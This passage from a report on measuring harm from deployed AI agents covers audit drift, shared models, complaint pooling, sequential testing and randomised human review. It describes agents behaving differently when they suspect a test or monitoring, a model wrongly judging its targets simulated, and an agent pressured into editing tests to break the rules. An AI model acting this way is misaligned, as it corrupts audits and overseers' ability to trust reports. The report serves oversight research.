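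Zhang and Esposito could not tell what caused the jump. Someone may have changed a setting that the repository didn't cover, or the supplier may have updated the model it served under a fixed version name. The mix of applicants may also have changed, since software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need a log of the prompts, the settings, the exact model supplied, and basic facts about who was using the agent.

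The same data give a rough idea of how long an evaluation stays useful. In the study's units, the uncertainty about the agent's quality h weeks after the last evaluation is approximately

√(0.003 + 0.0074h).

After five weeks the drift reaches 0.2 standard deviations, as large as the biggest change measured around any of the releases. By then the firm could no longer tell whether its agent had changed by that much. The five-week estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks, and the drift came in a few jumps rather than steadily. Still, it suggests that the public would learn little from an annual audit about how such an agent behaves for most of the year.

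Changes in measurement can also be mistaken for changes in the agent. A second regular reviewer joined in May and scored interviews from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first did. As a result, the raw average showed no trend over the whole period, although quality adjusted for reviewer rose by 0.53 standard deviations. This adjustment was possible only because the reviewers' batches overlapped. When an AI model does the grading, updating it can cause the same error, so auditors should have the old and new graders score some of the same work.

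Keeping a version log takes little work, but publishing every detail could show attackers which products still run a model with a known weakness. Companies could publish the dates of changes and give the details to a regulator. Auditors would also need access to the old versions, so someone would have to store flawed models securely and pay to run them.

### One model behind many products

If two rival tax-advice products run on the same model and give the same wrong advice, and their customers lose the same amount, comparing the products will show no harm. Such a comparison works only if one group was not exposed to the system under study, and here both were. For the same reason, twenty products built on one model don't provide twenty independent tests of its safety. Researchers found signs of joint profit maximisation in Australian battery bids only after matching the batteries to their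 software providers.

A register showing which model each product uses, and since when, would reveal the shared exposure. It would also let researchers study model updates using difference-in-differences. When a supplier updates its model, every product built on it may change on the same day, while products built on other suppliers' models do not. Researchers could then compare dozens of products in each group, provided the other suppliers didn't update their models at about the same time.

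Agent identifiers, which are marks attached to an agent's requests to show which agent made them, would help trace individual actions. Without them, it can be hard to reconstruct what an agent did, because the record is split among several companies. When an agent books a holiday, for example, the model's supplier, the travel app, the airline and the bank each hold part of the record.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as NIST AI 800-4, reports that identifiers are not yet standardised or mature. It draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It also warns that an identifier can compromise privacy even if it contains nothing about the user. If an agent visits a clinic's booking page and then orders a taxi, the times of the two requests may reveal whose agent it is.

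The system would also miss some agents. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so there may be no central organisation that sees how people use it. A study would then count some users as non-users, the same mislabelling that weakens estimates for pricing software. Banks and booking sites could reduce the problem by refusing agents without an identifier, but people with good reasons to remain anonymous would also lose access.

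### Harm to people who don't use the agent

An agent can help its users by making other people worse off. Suppose 200 people in a town each want one of 100 medical appointments, and at first they all have the same 50% chance. Half of them then start using an agent that checks for cancellations every few seconds. Users now get 70 of the appointments and non-users get 30. The agent has raised users' chances by 20 percentage points and lowered non-users' by 20, so the town as a whole has gained nothing. Comparing the two groups would wrongly put the agent's benefit at 40 points.

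The same interference distorts comparisons between rival landlords, but here it doubles the apparent benefit. Releasing the agent one town at a time would correctly measure its effect on each town as a whole, because the total would include both winners and losers. To show who lost, researchers would also need the clinic's records for people who never used the agent, since even complete agent logs would not cover them.

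### Outcomes that nobody records

An AI customer-service agent may wrongly tell customers that they don't qualify for a refund. The company's log shows a short conversation with no complaint, and the customers don't know they have lost money. Because nobody recorded the loss, researchers can't compare it across groups.

The problem is worst for small losses spread over many people. NIST AI 800-4 treats large-scale impacts as one of six categories of monitoring, along with others such as security and whether a system works as intended. Rao and colleagues found that measures of a system's benefit to people are still poorly developed, and that incident logs can miss harm spread over thousands of people, perhaps too thinly for any of them to notice. They add that open-weight models are hard to follow after release, and quote a workshop participant who called them "impossible to retract".

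The report collects these problems and leaves most of the solutions to future research. It covers only the measurement of AI systems and whatever they directly interact with, not broader economic trends. But harm like that found in fuel and rental markets would appear mainly in market-wide prices, because a tenant who pays $25 a month too much when landlords have stopped competing has no incident to log.

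Researchers could find some unrecorded harm by linking records of who used an agent to records held elsewhere of outcomes such as hospital admissions, court judgments or refused benefits. This would seriously intrude on users' privacy, since what people ask an agent to do may reveal their health, debts or relationships. Rao and colleagues note that companies may not be allowed to share activity logs containing personal data without consent. If researchers use only volunteers, their sample may not represent all users, a doubt that also applies to the study of UK drivers' pay.

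For rare harms, a case-control study would expose far fewer people's records. Researchers start with people who suffered the harm, choose similar people who did not, and compare how many in each group used the agent. If half the population uses the agent and it doubles the risk, two-thirds of the harmed group will be users, compared with half of the others. By the same statistical standards as before, about 130 people in each group would be enough, so researchers would need agent records for about 260 people instead of nearly 5 million. The cases would still have to come from a hospital or court register covering several million people. The design also doesn't remove the problem that users may have differed from non-users to begin with.

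### Pooled reports from individuals

Where no register exists, investigators can ask the people affected. Dai and colleagues propose schemes in which anyone affected by a particular system can report a bad experience, and an administrator looks for patterns and acts on them. Most AI incident databases instead collect news stories about many systems. A scheme could also accept reports from people who don't use the system themselves, such as a patient whose doctor uses an AI note-taker. Dai and colleagues know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

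Two US databases show why someone has to look for patterns in reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. To the authors' knowledge, patterns in those complaints have not led to further enforcement or new laws. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, exists to detect side effects that people report unusually often, and has led to the discovery of several. FairFare, which pooled ride-hailing drivers' pay records, contributed to new legislation.

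Who administers the reporting scheme also matters. The company that runs the agent knows when the agent changed and can fix it, but may ignore unwelcome results. An outside body has little information beyond the reports. Public complaints got the GPT-4o update reversed without a formal scheme, but the problem affected many people and made for entertaining posts. A less entertaining fault that harms a few hundred people might never attract enough attention.

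People also differ in how readily they report. Suppose young users make up 10% of an agent's users and 20% of its reports. They may suffer twice as much harm, or they may be twice as likely to report it. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show what follows if investigators can put a limit on the second possibility. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and it files at most b times as many reports per harmful event as the average, then

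the group's rate of harm ÷ the average rate ≥ β ÷ b.

With β = 2 and b = 1.25, young users suffer at least 1.6 times the average rate of harm. Investigators can't tell from the reports whether 1.25 is the right limit, so they would have to check a sample of users directly.

A change in the number of reports over time is just as hard to interpret, because a news story can double the number without any increase in harm. Comparing complaints about the agent with complaints it shouldn't affect partly corrects for this. In the study of the interview agent, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. This supported the reviewers' finding that the agent had improved, although the number of interview tickets hardly changed and the shift in applicants may have affected who complained.

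Reports may contain private conversations, and a rival or an activist group could flood a scheme with false reports. Requiring proof that the reporter had dealt with the agent would reduce fraud but make reporting slower and less anonymous.

### Checking reports as they arrive

An administrator who waits a year before analysing the reports lets a harmful agent run for a year. But checking every month at the usual 5% level creates false alarms. If each month's reports get a separate test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

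1 − 0.95¹² = 46%,

even if the agent is harmless. Testing the growing total each month raises the risk more slowly, because each total includes the earlier reports. With enough checks, though, a false alarm is still almost certain.

Sequential tests, which health agencies use to monitor vaccines and medical devices, solve this by demanding stronger evidence at each check. One version works like a series of bets that a group is overrepresented. The investigator starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after every report:

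new stake = old stake × [1 + λ(x − βμ)].

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, μ is the group's share of users, β is how much overrepresentation the investigator will tolerate, and λ sets the size of the bet. Suppose the group makes up 10% of users, β is 2 and λ is 1. Each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8, and every other report multiplies it by 0.8.

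If the group files exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The investigator can therefore check after every report, for as long as the scheme runs, and raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the group files half the reports, the alarm typically comes after about 17 reports.

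Watching many groups also causes more false alarms. With 29 groups, the stake must reach 20 × 29 = 580 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Because winning bets compound, the typical number of reports needed to reach that stake only doubles, to about 35.

Dai and colleagues ran tests of this kind on past VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They monitored 29 groups defined by age and sex and allowed a 10% risk of a false alarm. Depending on the method and the value of β, the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, on dates from 22 February to 20 April 2021. This was a favourable case because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. Someone monitoring an AI agent would first have to sort free-text complaints into types of harm, and testing many types would raise the threshold again.

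Like the matched shopping tests on Instacart, this method misses harm that falls on everyone equally. Investigators would need some other baseline to detect that, such as the rate of complaints about a comparable service.

### Agents that suspect a test

Audits rely on a system treating testers as it treats everyone else. Pricing software usually has little way to tell testers from real customers, but an AI agent may notice that a customer's details look invented. Suppose an agent takes a harmful shortcut in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of audit runs and 10% of real ones, the audit will find a rate of 1.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%), while the rate in real use is 4.6%.

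The error can also go in the opposite direction, because an agent may take more risks if it thinks nobody real will get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that a model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated.

Auditors can look for such a gap by comparing their results with a sample of records from ordinary use. They need access to real people's conversations, or at least a trusted party who can read them and report totals. Realistic test accounts would also help, but a company's terms may forbid them, and an agent working on a realistic task may send real messages or spend real money. A rule protecting researchers who use undisclosed accounts would therefore need to require them to block such actions before they take effect.

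Monitoring in ordinary use can also be unreliable. Rao and colleagues warn that some systems may behave differently when they detect that they are being monitored. Records kept elsewhere, such as injury reports or bank refunds, are harder for an agent to influence in this way. This is one advantage of studying outcomes, as the fuel and taxi studies do, over studying the agent's own account of its work.

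### Randomising within an agent's run

A company that has released an agent to everyone can still create a comparison group. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomising at individual steps. Each time an agent is about to do something, such as cancel an order, a reviewer is assigned at random either to check the action first or to let it through. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 cancellations, each in a separate run. If 82% of the runs with a review end well and 76% of the others do, reviewing cancellations raises the share that end well by about 6 percentage points. The method needs no access to the model's internal workings, but someone must be able to pause the agent's actions.

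Sawarni and colleagues tested this on simulated customer-service tasks. The agents ran on GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, with GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer. For GPT-5 nano, reviews improved results both when the agent looked up information and when it changed a customer's records. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups made almost no difference on average but helped when the agent retrieved account details.

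One set of 2,280 randomised GPT-5 nano runs also gave estimates for nine policies, each reviewing a single kind of action. Testing those policies directly took 456 runs each, or 4,104 in total, and gave broadly similar results. The estimates from the randomised runs rely on an extra assumption about how the effects of successive reviews combine.

The method can also show when an agent is most vulnerable to pressure. In a coding test, the researchers randomly gave an agent based on Qwen3.5 Flash either neutral feedback or hostile messages urging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The hostile messages raised the violation rate by 3.3 percentage points after the agent's first failed attempt and by 9.4 points when it had one attempt left. The intervals around these figures overlap, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. All of these results come from fairly small models on benchmark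 tasks, and stronger agents in real jobs may respond differently.

The main limit of these experiments for judging harm to the public is that they can't show whether people would be better off without the agent, because they compare an agent under more supervision with the same agent under less. They also assume that one run doesn't affect another, which is false if two agents compete for the same appointment.

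Reviews slow the agent down, and if a fair coin flip decides whether each risky action is reviewed, half of them go ahead unchecked. A company could instead review a random 90% of them, but it would then need about 2.8 times as many decisions to measure the effect as precisely, because so few would go unreviewed.
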